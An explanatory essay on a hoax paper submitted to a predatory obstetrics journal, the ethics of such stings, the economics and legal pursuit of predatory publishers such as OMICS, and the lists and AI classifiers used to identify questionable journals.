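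The closest thing to a test of that danger is bixonimania, an eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg invented. According to Thorpe, writing on the careers website AcademicJobs, fake blog posts and preprints described the condition in 2024, and AI models later presented it as real. The website is a weak source, and it is hard to tell how much the preprints contributed because the blog posts described the condition too. Even if the account is right, it shows only that AI tools repeated a fiction from the web, not that any patient believed it.

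## Is it right to submit a hoax paper?

Diago gave the journal a false name, false data and false references. The people he dealt with behaved worse, but that alone does not settle whether he was entitled to deceive them.

### The argument under Diago's post

A reader who signed as Kadubu Kadubu commented on the Retraction Watch post "from an editor's perspective". The reader asked whether submitting a fake paper broke the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers. The reader also asked about legal action, and proposed sending Diago's name to every publisher so that they could refuse his work. The reader thought that a false name and fake data breach publishing ethics whatever the author wants to prove.

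Diago replied that COPE's guidelines tell editors how to ensure the quality of what they publish. He invited the editor to send his name and the post to every journal except those on Beall's list. This was funny but a poor answer, since an editor's negligence does not excuse an author from being honest. A better reply later in the thread concluded that "No editor wasted time here", because the objection assumes that a predatory journal has an academic editor.

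That is probably true of the people who wrote to Diago, but a hoax can still hurt real academics. After a Bentham journal accepted Philip Davis's computer-generated paper in 2009, its editor-in-chief resigned, although he had never seen the manuscript (Siebert and Schreven, 2019, *Protean Uses of Trust*). A defender of hoaxes can answer that the editor had lent his name to a journal he did not control, and that readers were better off once he removed it.

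Another reader wanted more hoaxes and compared Diago's paper to a radiotracer, a substance that doctors follow through the body, and to a friendly hacker's test of a computer system. A regulator could send known fakes to journals, warn any that accepted one, and then threaten those journals with the loss of their indexing.

Friendly hackers normally have the owner's permission, and people who submit hoax papers could get permission from journals too. A selective index such as DOAJ could require journals that apply to agree to unannounced tests. That would address most of the complaint about deception, though the tests would still use up reviewers' time and would miss every journal that never applies.

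### Do hoaxes damage trust?

Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib (2016) wrote the fullest criticism of John Bohannon's experiment for *Science*. Journals commonly require authors to confirm that no other journal is considering the paper, and Bohannon had sent versions of his to 304. He took up editors' time and never apologised. Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib also see a double standard, because Bohannon received praise, while a working scientist who did the same to a large commercial publisher could expect a publishing ban.

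Defenders of hoax papers usually reply that rules against fake data exist to protect readers, and that readers learned something true from Bohannon's hoax. Afterwards, DOAJ removed 114 journals, and the trade association for open-access publishers ended the membership of two companies. This is a good defence of the outcome, but not a rebuttal to the charge of a double standard.

In 2016, Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib treated deception as a last resort. They defended reporters for *Science* who posed as graduate students to investigate Chinese agencies that sold authorship of papers, because there was perhaps no other way to get the evidence.

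Teixeira da Silva, Turp and Daly (2025) go further in *Sting operations in biomedical publishing violate truthfulness and undermine trust in research*. (A "sting" is a hoax meant to catch a journal out.) They argue that people who submit hoaxes make themselves untrustworthy, just as people who fake research do, and that using a false name makes a hoax at least as bad as fake research. They recommend exposing bad work through open criticism.

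The comparison with fraud is unconvincing because a fraud has to stay hidden to succeed, while a hoax like Diago's has no point until its author reveals it. Diago gave up his pseudonym when he told the story. The practical worry behind the comparison is that a cheat who gets caught could claim to have been running a hoax all along. Diago is protected from that suspicion because he planted jokes, such as a citation to Cheatillo, that nobody trying to pass off a fraudulent paper would include.

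Scientists also disagree about how hoaxes affect trust. Siebert and Schreven interviewed 28 biomedical scientists in Britain, some of them journal editors. Those who approved of hoaxes thought that exposing weak reviewing would lead to fixes and so restore trust. Others feared that the headlines would persuade taxpayers that all journals are broken. Some would accept a hoax only if no journal ended up publishing it. Diago's fails that condition. Bohannon withdrew his paper after each acceptance, but one interviewee complained that some journals had published it anyway, so his apparently fails too. One editor said they might never review for a journal again after unknowingly reviewing a hoax for it.

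### What COPE has said

For *Assessing the Ethics of Stings, Including from the Prism of Guidelines*, Teixeira da Silva (2021) searched the guidance of COPE, ICMJE and the Council of Science Editors and found no COPE rule about hoaxes. Several of the three bodies' rules treat fake or falsified elements in a paper as unethical. The editor who challenged Diago could fairly cite those rules, but they were not written for self-confessed hoaxes.

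In 2013 COPE published a response to Bohannon's experiment that did not condemn him. It admitted that some of its own members might have accepted his paper, and offered them advice on retracting it. It worried most that press coverage would cast doubt on all scientific publishing and confuse the public about what to believe.

COPE's forum, where editors bring difficult cases, has also discussed a satirical clinical trial. The journal that published it knew it was a joke, which was stated outright in the acknowledgements. Researchers mistook it for a real trial and built a table from its "data" in a systematic review, a study that pools all the research on a question. The editor who had published the review demanded that the satirists retract their article. The forum saw no grounds for a retraction and held the researchers responsible for not reading the article properly. But it said that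 journals must label satire clearly, preferably also in the metadata that computers read.

This case undermines the defence that nobody could take Diago's paper seriously. People who were supposed to read carefully missed an explicit statement, and his paper does not contain one. Only the journal could add a label to the published article, and it was still treating the paper as real when it wrote to him in March 2026.

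### Sokal and the defence that he invented nothing

In 1996, Alan Sokal hoaxed *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies. His essay claimed that quantum gravity, a speculative theory of space and time at very small scales, supports progressive politics. He filled it with errors a physics undergraduate would notice, to see whether the editors would print nonsense that sounded good and flattered their views. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Sokal affair*, they asked him to cut much of the philosophy and most of the footnotes, but published it anyway without consulting a physicist. They later said the journal was a place for open inquiry and that the essay was not offered as a contribution to physics.

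In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, Sokal (1996) revealed his hoax the same month it was published. He conceded that professional communities depend on trust and deception undermines it. But every work he cited was real and every quotation was accurate, so the editors had all they needed to judge the argument. He concealed only that he did not believe it. Siebert and Schreven object that he still needed the editors to believe the essay was sincere, and they are right that this is deception, though a mild kind.

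The literary scholar Stanley Fish thought the deception in Sokal's hoax was serious. He argued in *The New York Times* that researchers have to take their colleagues' reports on faith, so Sokal was the one endangering intellectual standards. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel replied in a letter printed in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996). They wrote that a referee has to trust a report of an experiment because it is generally impossible to check. They said this doesn't apply to an essay, which an editor should judge by its reasoning rather than its author's sincerity.

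Diago cannot use Sokal's defence, because he invented an experiment, its results and a list of sources. By Boghossian and Nagel's distinction, his paper is the kind that a referee has to take partly on trust. But their reason for the distinction helps him, because a referee can see that an experiment on cravings for prime numbers is absurd without being able to check whether 60 women took part.

### The "grievance studies" papers

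In 2018 Peter Boghossian, James Lindsay and Helen Pluckrose announced that they had spent a year writing hoax papers on gender, race and sexuality. In their Areo article *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (2018), they described their targets as respected peer-reviewed journals in fields they considered corrupted by politics. Times Higher Education reported that they sent out at least 20 papers and had seven accepted before a *Wall Street Journal* writer found them out. Four of the seven were published.

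In the best-known paper, the supposed author claimed to have examined the genitals of 10,000 dogs in parks and questioned their owners, and concluded that training men like dogs could reduce rape culture. The journal recognised it for excellence. Lagerspetz (2021), in *The Grievance Studies Affair Project*, judges the whole exercise unethical and badly designed. He found that papers did better if they claimed to rest on empirical data, and worse at journals with higher impact factors. From Boghossian and Nagel's argument, we would expect invented data to help, since reviewers have to take data on trust.

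Peter Boghossian taught philosophy at Portland State University, which opened two inquiries into the project. His co-authors quote the university's letters in Areo's *Academic Freedom or Social Justice* (2019), a partisan but detailed account. In November 2018 a committee called the dog-park paper an unambiguous case of data fabrication and recommended further investigation. In December the university's institutional review board, which approves research on people, decided that the project was research and that the editors and reviewers were its human subjects. Boghossian had therefore needed the board's approval, which he had not requested.

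Only the second charge seems to have lasted. TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, reports that the university's final letter cleared him of fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. In July 2019 the university barred him from sponsored research and research on people until he completed training he had not yet taken, according to The College Fix's *Portland State bans professor from research for getting ‘grievance studies’ hoaxes published*. He resigned in 2021, alleging harassment and a lack of free speech. So the case is a poor precedent for the claim that a hoax is scientific fraud. It does give some support to Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib's complaint about double standards, since a university disciplined an academic for using much the same method that a journalist had been praised for.

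Lindsay and Pluckrose argue that the approval rule makes such audits impossible, because a journal that has consented to a test knows it is coming. Readers of their article replied that review boards can approve deception when a study needs it. It is unclear whether this board would have approved a plan to embarrass its subjects.

Flier (2019), in *An exposé of lax publishing standards is not research misconduct*, asked whether the hoax was research at all or closer to journalism. The same question arises about Diago. Portland State University counts as a human subject any living person about whom an investigator obtains and studies information through interaction, and treats findings meant for an outside audience as research. Read literally, that could cover his emails with Susan Lee and Robbie Williams. But American regulations exempt journalism that focuses on the specific people it describes,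 and Diago wrote about one journal without measuring anything. The rules have an odd consequence here. A hoaxer who wants to learn something about journals in general is more likely to need permission than one who plays a prank on a single office. (Diago works in Spain, so none of these rules bound him.)

Diago's case resembles the 2018 hoaxes in that he fabricated data and held a university post. It differs mainly in its target, because the three earlier hoaxers submitted uninvited to journals respected in their fields and used the acceptances to condemn whole disciplines. Diago answered spam from a journal that wanted his money, and he made no claim about obstetrics as a field.

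### What counts for and against Diago's paper

The invitation matters because critics often liken hoaxes to entrapment, in which an investigator induces someone to do wrong. Here the journal approached Diago, and he did not press it to accept the paper. Its staff may be badly paid clerks who deserve some sympathy, but he only gave them an opportunity to do what the journal said it already did.

He also wasted very little of anyone's time, judging by how quickly the office dealt with the paper. If an unpaid specialist did write the review, that person has only a small grievance, since the review contains so little work. Bohannon's hoax took more of honest people's time. Dozens of journals sent him real scientific criticism, and the editor who turned the paper down at *Biology Open* had to handle it like any other. In the journal's editorial, Hackett and colleagues treated this as a test they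 were pleased to have passed, so not every editor resents losing the time.

Diago is harder to defend on what happened after the paper was accepted. Laine, Babski, Bachelet and colleagues (2025), most of them editors of medical journals, warn that predatory journals endanger the public by spreading unvetted health information, and a hoax in an obstetrics journal adds to it. His paper is very unlikely to hurt anyone, because treating anxiety with non-Euclidean geometry is too absurd an idea for a midwife to try. Bohannon took a much greater risk in 2015. He and his co-authors ran a diet study, searched the data until something looked significant, and published the finding that chocolate helps people lose weight. He then boasted that he had fooled millions. The stunt exposed careless health reporting, as intended, but it did so by giving the public false diet advice.

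A reader of Diago's post defended leaving such papers in print, arguing that if the literature is full of garbage, some of it should at least be obvious. That works for people who see the title, but less well once databases and AI summaries have passed the paper on. The most reasonable criticism of what Diago did is that, as of March, he had not asked the journal to take the paper down. He had stopped writing to the journal before he found the paper online. It might have ignored his request or demanded money first, but asking would have taken only one email.

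The hoax was disclosed about two months after Diago found his paper online. That was faster than in the grievance studies project, which ran for about a year and ended when a reporter intervened, but slower than in Sokal's hoax or a 2024 parody about neurosurgery on Saturn, whose authors quickly explained themselves on PubPeer, as Trial and Error recounts. A PubPeer comment on the day Diago found his paper would have warned some readers without spoiling the story much.

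*Stinging predatory journals* (Larson and Shelomi, 2025) argues that hoaxes are useful and proposes rules for them. A hoax paper should contain warning signs that would stop it at a reputable journal, its author should reveal the hoax publicly, and nobody should pay the publisher or put themselves at risk. Diago followed nearly all of these rules, but he took some risk by writing from his university account, which gave the journal an employer to complain to.

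Researchers can learn a good deal about journals without lying, simply by reading their websites. *Potential predatory and legitimate biomedical journals*, a comparison of what journals publish about themselves, found that 13% of the suspected predatory journals had a retraction policy, compared with 56% of the others. But a website doesn't show whether anybody reads the manuscripts. Submitting a sound paper wouldn't show this either, because a journal that read it and one that didn't might both accept it. The *British Medical Journal* used a more honest method in 1998, when Fiona Godlee, a member of its editorial staff, sent more than 200 of its regular reviewers an article with eight deliberate mistakes. None of them found all eight. This method deceives only the reviewers, but it requires an editor who wants to know whether they are doing their job.

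A deceptive submission was probably the only way for an outsider to test this journal's reviewing, but the test didn't require publication. Diago could have tried to prevent publication by withdrawing the paper when it was accepted, as Bohannon did. At most, this would have kept Diago from learning that the journal publishes papers without being paid.

It is harder to say whether the knowledge justified the lie. After his Star Wars hoax, Neuroskeptic told readers it was a reminder of something "we already knew", and Diago said much the same about his own hoax. If everyone knows that such journals don't review papers, another hoax adds little to justify the deception. A defender could reply that this general knowledge doesn't help an author who has been invited to submit to a particular journal and wants to know about that one. Cobey and colleagues prefer systematic studies but acknowledge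 that a single hoax is informative about the journal that accepts it.

Someone who judges the hoax by its consequences will probably conclude that it did a little good and very little harm, and that a prompt request for withdrawal would have reduced the harm. The editor who challenged Diago held that a person who teaches research integrity should not submit false work to anyone, even scammers, regardless of the consequences or any further facts about the journal.

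## Why these journals survive, and how they can be identified

Six weeks after Retraction Watch published Diago's story, the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* was still asking him to pay. The journal found Diago through an unsolicited email, and most people who receive such an email will never have heard of the hoax, so exposure hurts the journal less than it would hurt a publisher that depends on its reputation.

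A publisher can also easily replace a journal's ruined name. Daniel Acuña, a computer scientist who studies research integrity, compares the hunt for these journals to "whack-a-mole" in the University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (2025), because after someone catches one, another appears, usually from the same company with a new website and name. He told Beadle in *AI Helps Spot 1,000 “Questionable” Journals* about research suggesting that some companies generate journals with software and reuse the code for the replacement.

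### How many there are

One frequently quoted count of predatory journals comes from Cabells, an American company that sells information about journals. Its Predatory Reports database, launched in 2017, listed 10,000 journals in 2019, 15,000 in 2021 and 20,274 on 30 January 2026, according to Research Information's *Cabells’ Predatory Reports database passes 20,000-journal milestone* (2026). The health-information forum HIFA reposted the company's press release in *Cabells’ Predatory Reports Database Hits 20,000 Deceptive Journals* (2026), adding that things seemed to be getting "decidedly worse".

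That may be true, but the count can't show it. It includes only journals that Cabells has found, examined and judged deceptive, so it rises when the company works faster as well as when new journals open. The press release credits a technology upgrade for the latest additions. The list's growth also slowed from about 2,500 journals a year between 2019 and 2021 to little more than 1,000 a year after that, which doesn't suggest a recent explosion.

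The number of separate, working journals is probably lower than 20,000. ECOOM, the centre that monitors research in Flanders, found 18,398 entries in the Cabells database in September 2024, and noted that they included multiple duplicates and many journals with no ISSN (the serial number that identifies a periodical). Cabells also has a commercial interest in a large total, since a longer list is easier to sell.

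A journal with almost no costs doesn't need many paying authors. *‘Predatory’ open access*, Shen and Björk's 2015 market study, identified more than 11,000 journals through Beall's list. The Journalist's Resource gives their estimate of the number of predatory journals as 8,000, and BioSpace's *$50 Million Judgment Against Omics Underlines Problem With Predatory Scientific Publishers* puts the 2014 market at about $75 million. That is an average of roughly $9,400 a year per journal. A little over three authors paying the fee that the obstetrics journal asked of Diago would bring in that much. The average hides large differences between publishers, and the figures are more than ten years old.

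### Why authors pay

Some authors pay these journals by mistake and others on purpose. After reading about Diago, authors who fear being cheated will avoid the obstetrics journal, but those who need another publication on their CV by the end of the year will learn that it prints anything within three weeks.

Researchers disagree about how many authors publish in these journals knowingly. Jennifer Byrne told Lius that research does not support treating authors as victims. Lius's article also refers to a 2019 literature review by T. F. Frandsen on why researchers choose such journals. In *Fake scientific journals are here to stay*, Orduña-Malea (2025) blames authors, journals and institutions for the breakdown of scientific publishing, but thinks that many of them contribute unconsciously, others out of ignorance and only a few deliberately.

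Neither of them gives a figure, and surveys of authors are an unreliable way to get one, because somebody who knowingly bought a publication has good reason to claim that the journal deceived him, or to ignore the questionnaire. There is less dispute about where the authors work. The University of Colorado Boulder names China, India and Iran as common targets, because research institutions there may be young and the pressure to publish is high. Acuña told Beadle that many authors in questionable journals come from the Global South.

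Paying the fee can make financial sense for a researcher who knows the journal is predatory. If, hypothetically, one more publication leads to a promotion worth $1,000 a year, the researcher recovers a $2,949 fee within three years. The fee can pay off because the employer rewards the publication without reading it.

### What assessments reward

Spain, where Diago works, rewards publications through a national scheme. Academics can ask the state to assess their research every six years. They submit five works from the period, and each approved period, called a *sexenio*, permanently raises their pay. Universities also consider the number of sexenios when deciding on promotions.

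The scheme considers only five works, so it doesn't reward quantity. But for years the assessors relied heavily on journals' impact factors. An applicant would have gained little from a paper in an obscure journal without an impact factor, while a paper in a fast, high-volume journal with a good one could count in full. The scheme therefore helped the large publishers at the questionable end of the InterAcademy Partnership's spectrum more than the kind of journal that spammed Diago.

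Spain's assessment agency, ANECA, changed its criteria at the end of 2023. Applicants now have to argue for the quality and influence of each work, and assessors no longer rely on the journal's impact factor alone. This should help, since a convincing argument is harder to buy than a place in a ranked journal. But it also means more work for assessors, who may fall back on the journal's name when they are short of time.

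Universities can profit from inflated records too, and the best evidence comes from mathematics. In November 2023 Clarivate, the company that calculates impact factors, dropped the subject from its annual list of highly cited researchers. Mathematicians publish and cite relatively little, so a small group can reach the top of the list by citing one another. *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (Agricola, Heller, Schilders and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings of a working group set up by the International Mathematical Union and its counterpart for applied mathematics.

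The working group drew on an earlier analysis of the 89 mathematicians on Clarivate's 2019 list. Eleven of them gave their main employer as China Medical University in Taiwan, which has no mathematics programme. Only five of the 89 had won any of 29 major prizes in the field. The median self-citation rate on the list was about 13%, compared with 7% among the 1,000 most cited authors in a database that mathematicians curate. Seven of the 89 had papers in Retraction Watch's database of retractions.

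A university gains from employing such people because the Shanghai ranking, which influences where students apply, counts highly cited researchers. China Medical University was in the world's top 300 in 2022, but only in the top 500 by 2024, after Clarivate had excluded mathematics. Agricola and colleagues assume that the exclusion caused the fall. They don't test this, but it is plausible given how many of the university's listed researchers were mathematicians.

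Their findings concern citations more than predatory journals. Hindawi, which Wiley had bought, published most of the mathematics journals with several retractions, and Springer Nature closed one of its own journals after failing to rid it of a group whose members cited one another. So the same incentives also damage established publishers.

The group's second report, *How to Fight Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (2025), advises universities to judge people by their best papers and to stop requiring a set number of publications for a doctorate. The advice is sound, but a university that follows it alone may fall in the rankings. Schubotz and Solovej (2025), in *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics*, put more hope in journals that charge neither readers nor authors, which Europe is already developing. Such journals earn nothing extra by accepting a paper, but they still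 need funding, and an author with a weak paper and a deadline could still submit it elsewhere.

Flanders has kept a funding formula that rewards publications, but it checks where they appeared. *Identifying publications in questionable journals in the context of performance-based research funding* (Eykens, Guns and colleagues, 2019) describes five yearly screenings of the articles that universities submitted in the social sciences and humanities. A funder who does this can refuse to reward papers in predatory journals, which removes the incentive for researchers who knowingly pay to publish in them. But screening requires a reliable way to tell which journals are predatory, and the available methods all have serious gaps.

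### The case against OMICS

Unlike a hoaxer, a court can order a publisher to stop lying. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, sued the Hyderabad publisher OMICS, two related companies and their owner, Srinubabu Gedela. The FTC accused them of faking peer review, naming editors who had never agreed to serve and hiding fees until authors had submitted their articles. OMICS also refused to let authors withdraw articles, so they couldn't publish them elsewhere. Diago's journal tried the same tactic in its March 2026 email.

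Physics Today's *Academic publisher fined $50 million for deceptive practices* reports that more than half of 69,000 OMICS articles had apparently not been reviewed. In March 2019 a federal judge in Nevada ruled for the FTC without a trial, prohibited the false claims and ordered the defendants to pay $50.1 million. According to The Wire's *Hyderabad-based OMICS fined $50 million for deceptive practices*, that sum was the group's gross revenue from August 2011 to July 2017, minus $609,289 in refunds. OMICS had therefore taken in about $8.5 million a year and refunded roughly 1% of it.

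(Agricola and colleagues date the final judgment to May 2022 and quote several findings from it. The document they cite is the FTC's own request for judgment, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Federal Trade Commission v. OMICS Group Inc* lists as the motion before the judge. The quotations are the FTC's accusations, although the judge went on to accept its case.)

OMICS appealed and lost. In the Ninth Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. OMICS Group Inc* (2020), all three judges agreed that it had deceived its customers about peer review, fees, impact factors and editorial boards. They concluded that the false claims misled ordinary consumers, so some authors were victims, however many others knew what they were buying.

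The judges disagreed only about how much OMICS should pay. OMICS also ran conferences, and the FTC's expert had found false claims about organisers or participants in 60 of 100 conference advertisements. Judge Hunsaker argued that the FTC could not treat all the conference income as the proceeds of deception when its own evidence suggested that about 40% of the advertisements might have been honest. The other two judges held that OMICS had to prove which income had not come from deception, and that it had offered only general denials.

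OMICS probably never paid the judgment. In 2019 an FTC official told Physics Today that colleagues were looking for American bank accounts connected to Gedela's businesses. BioSpace questioned whether a company based in India would hand over the money, and no report of a payment has come to light. OMICS continued to publish after the judgment. *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences*, a 2025 study, took its sample of 26 medical journals from the OMICS website, and journals connected to OMICS accepted ChatGPT-written papers from Burgiss and colleagues.

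The FTC would now find it harder to bring a second case like this. According to SCOTUSblog's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously in April 2021 that the FTC could not recover money from deceptive companies under the section of the law it had long used to do so. OMICS had lost its appeal seven months earlier without raising this point. According to Public Citizen's *9th Circuit*, a court later refused to use the new ruling to undo an old judgment against a different defendant, so the order against OMICS probably stands. But the FTC must now complete a slower procedure of its own before it can ask a court for money, so a small publisher that can move its website and bank account within days has little to fear.

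### Lists of bad journals

Beall's list was free, and an author could search it in seconds. Its main weaknesses now are its reliance on his own judgment and its age. It omits every publisher that started after 2017 and still includes listed publishers that have improved since then.

Cabells still adds journals to its list of predatory journals. Its staff apply more than 70 criteria, and subscribers can read a report on what each listed journal did wrong. The University of Graz's *Cabells International Predatory Reports* explains that the company grades each breach as severe, moderate or minor, so that readers can tell fraud from ordinary poor quality. But researchers whose universities don't subscribe can't see any of this, and they include many of the people these journals target. *How to Fight Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* describes the list as paywalled and declines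 to comment on its quality.

They also looked at two lists maintained by governments or national academies. China's 2020 list contained only ten journals with mathematical content, and Algeria's was incomplete, but the mathematics journals on both deserved to be there. They think a complete list is virtually impossible, partly because good journals turn bad and bad ones sometimes recover. So a listing is a useful warning, especially if it is recent and gives reasons, but a journal's absence from every list is very weak evidence that it is sound.

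### Checklists and classifiers

A checklist can be used on journals that nobody has listed yet. *The Predation Index* (Hinze, Stockemer and Reidy, 2025) proposes one with ten items for political and social scientists. (Stockemer is the political scientist who sent ChatGPT papers to 68 journals.) The index measures how predatory a journal is, so it can give an intermediate score to one that is honest about its fees but careless about review. Hinze and colleagues concede that people will apply the items somewhat subjectively, so two careful researchers could give the same journal different scores. Each researcher also has to go through the checklist for every journal that writes to them.

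Han Zhuang, Lizheng Liang and Acuña tried to identify questionable journals automatically, and published the results in *Science Advances* in August 2025. They trained a computer model on 12,869 journals in DOAJ, the selective index of open-access journals, and 2,536 that DOAJ had removed for questionable practices. The model checks a journal's website for signs such as a missing editorial board, an unprofessional design or code that resembles another journal's. It also checks the publication record for signs such as authors who often cite themselves or list many affiliations. Acuña told Beadle that many websites block automatic visits, so the team relied mainly on publication records for a larger test.

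Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect ‘predatory’ journals* reports that the model flagged 1,437 of the 15,191 journals in that test. The team estimated that 345 of these were false alarms and that the model had missed about 1,780 questionable journals. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these figures.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
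| Questionable | 1,092 | 1,780 | 2,872 |
| Sound | 345 | 11,974 | 12,319 |
| Total | 1,437 | 13,754 | 15,191 |

Of the journals the tool flagged, about 76% were questionable (1,092 of 1,437). Acuña told Beadle that the tool has a false positive rate of around 24%, which is the share of flagged journals that were sound. The tool flagged only 2.8% of all sound journals (345 of 12,319), not the quarter that "false positive rate" might suggest.

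The model's greater weakness is that it caught only 38% of the questionable journals (1,092 of 2,872). A pass should give an author little reassurance, because a journal picked at random from the sample had a 19% chance of being questionable, and one that passed still had a 13% chance.

A flag is more reliable when the journal comes from a source where questionable journals are common. Suppose a librarian runs the model on 1,000 carefully chosen journals, of which only 20 are questionable. At the same error rates, it would flag about eight of those and about 27 sound journals, so more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong. If the 1,000 journals instead came from spam invitations and 900 were questionable, the model would flag about 342 of those and only about three sound ones. Nearly all its flags would be right, but it would miss about 558 questionable journals.

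The team can adjust the threshold for flagging a journal. Lowering it would catch more bad journals but also wrongly flag more good ones, and Acuña compares the choice to deciding how strict airport security should be. Wherever the threshold is set, he wants people to make the final decision.

These are estimates. Human experts checked only a subset of the flagged journals, according to the University of Colorado Boulder, so nobody has confirmed that 1,092 of them are questionable. "Questionable" means resembling the journals that DOAJ removed, and DOAJ can remove a journal for giving no information about its editorial board. Such a journal may be badly run without being predatory. Acuña disclosed a financial interest, having founded ReviewerZero AI, a company that offers the tool to research-integrity staff.

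An earlier classifier did much worse when tested on well-regarded journals. *Unveiling the Predators* (2026), a review of detection methods, reports that Teixeira da Silva and colleagues ran it in 2023 on the FT50, the 50 journals that the *Financial Times* uses to rank business schools. It labelled 88% of them as suspected predatory journals. The newer model hasn't made mistakes on that scale in any published test, but the earlier result is a good reason to test any such tool on journals of known quality before using it to judge unfamiliar ones.

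Publishers can also learn what these tools look for. *Journal indexation and predatory publishing*, an article for family doctors in Malaysia, warns that clumsy language and crude websites are no longer reliable signs of a predatory journal, because AI can now produce a polished site and convincing policies. Byrne told Lius that a tool combining many features should be harder to fool. Citation patterns, for example, take more effort to fake than a web page. But new journals have no citations to examine, and a publisher that keeps changing its name can keep launching them.

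### What Diago could have seen beforehand

Before submitting, Diago could have noticed that the invitation was far outside his field and that the journal's website did not list Henry Jackson, who sent the invitation. According to a reader who commented on his post, an archived copy of Beall's list also names the publisher. The threats and the early demand for payment came only after submission, too late to keep an honest author from handing over a manuscript.

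An obstetrician would have had less reason for suspicion, because the invitation would have matched her field. She could still have looked for Jackson's name on the journal's website, but a journal can list invented people as staff, or real people without their permission, as OMICS did. It would be safer to find a listed editor's address on a university website and write to ask whether he or she works for the journal and has heard of Jackson.
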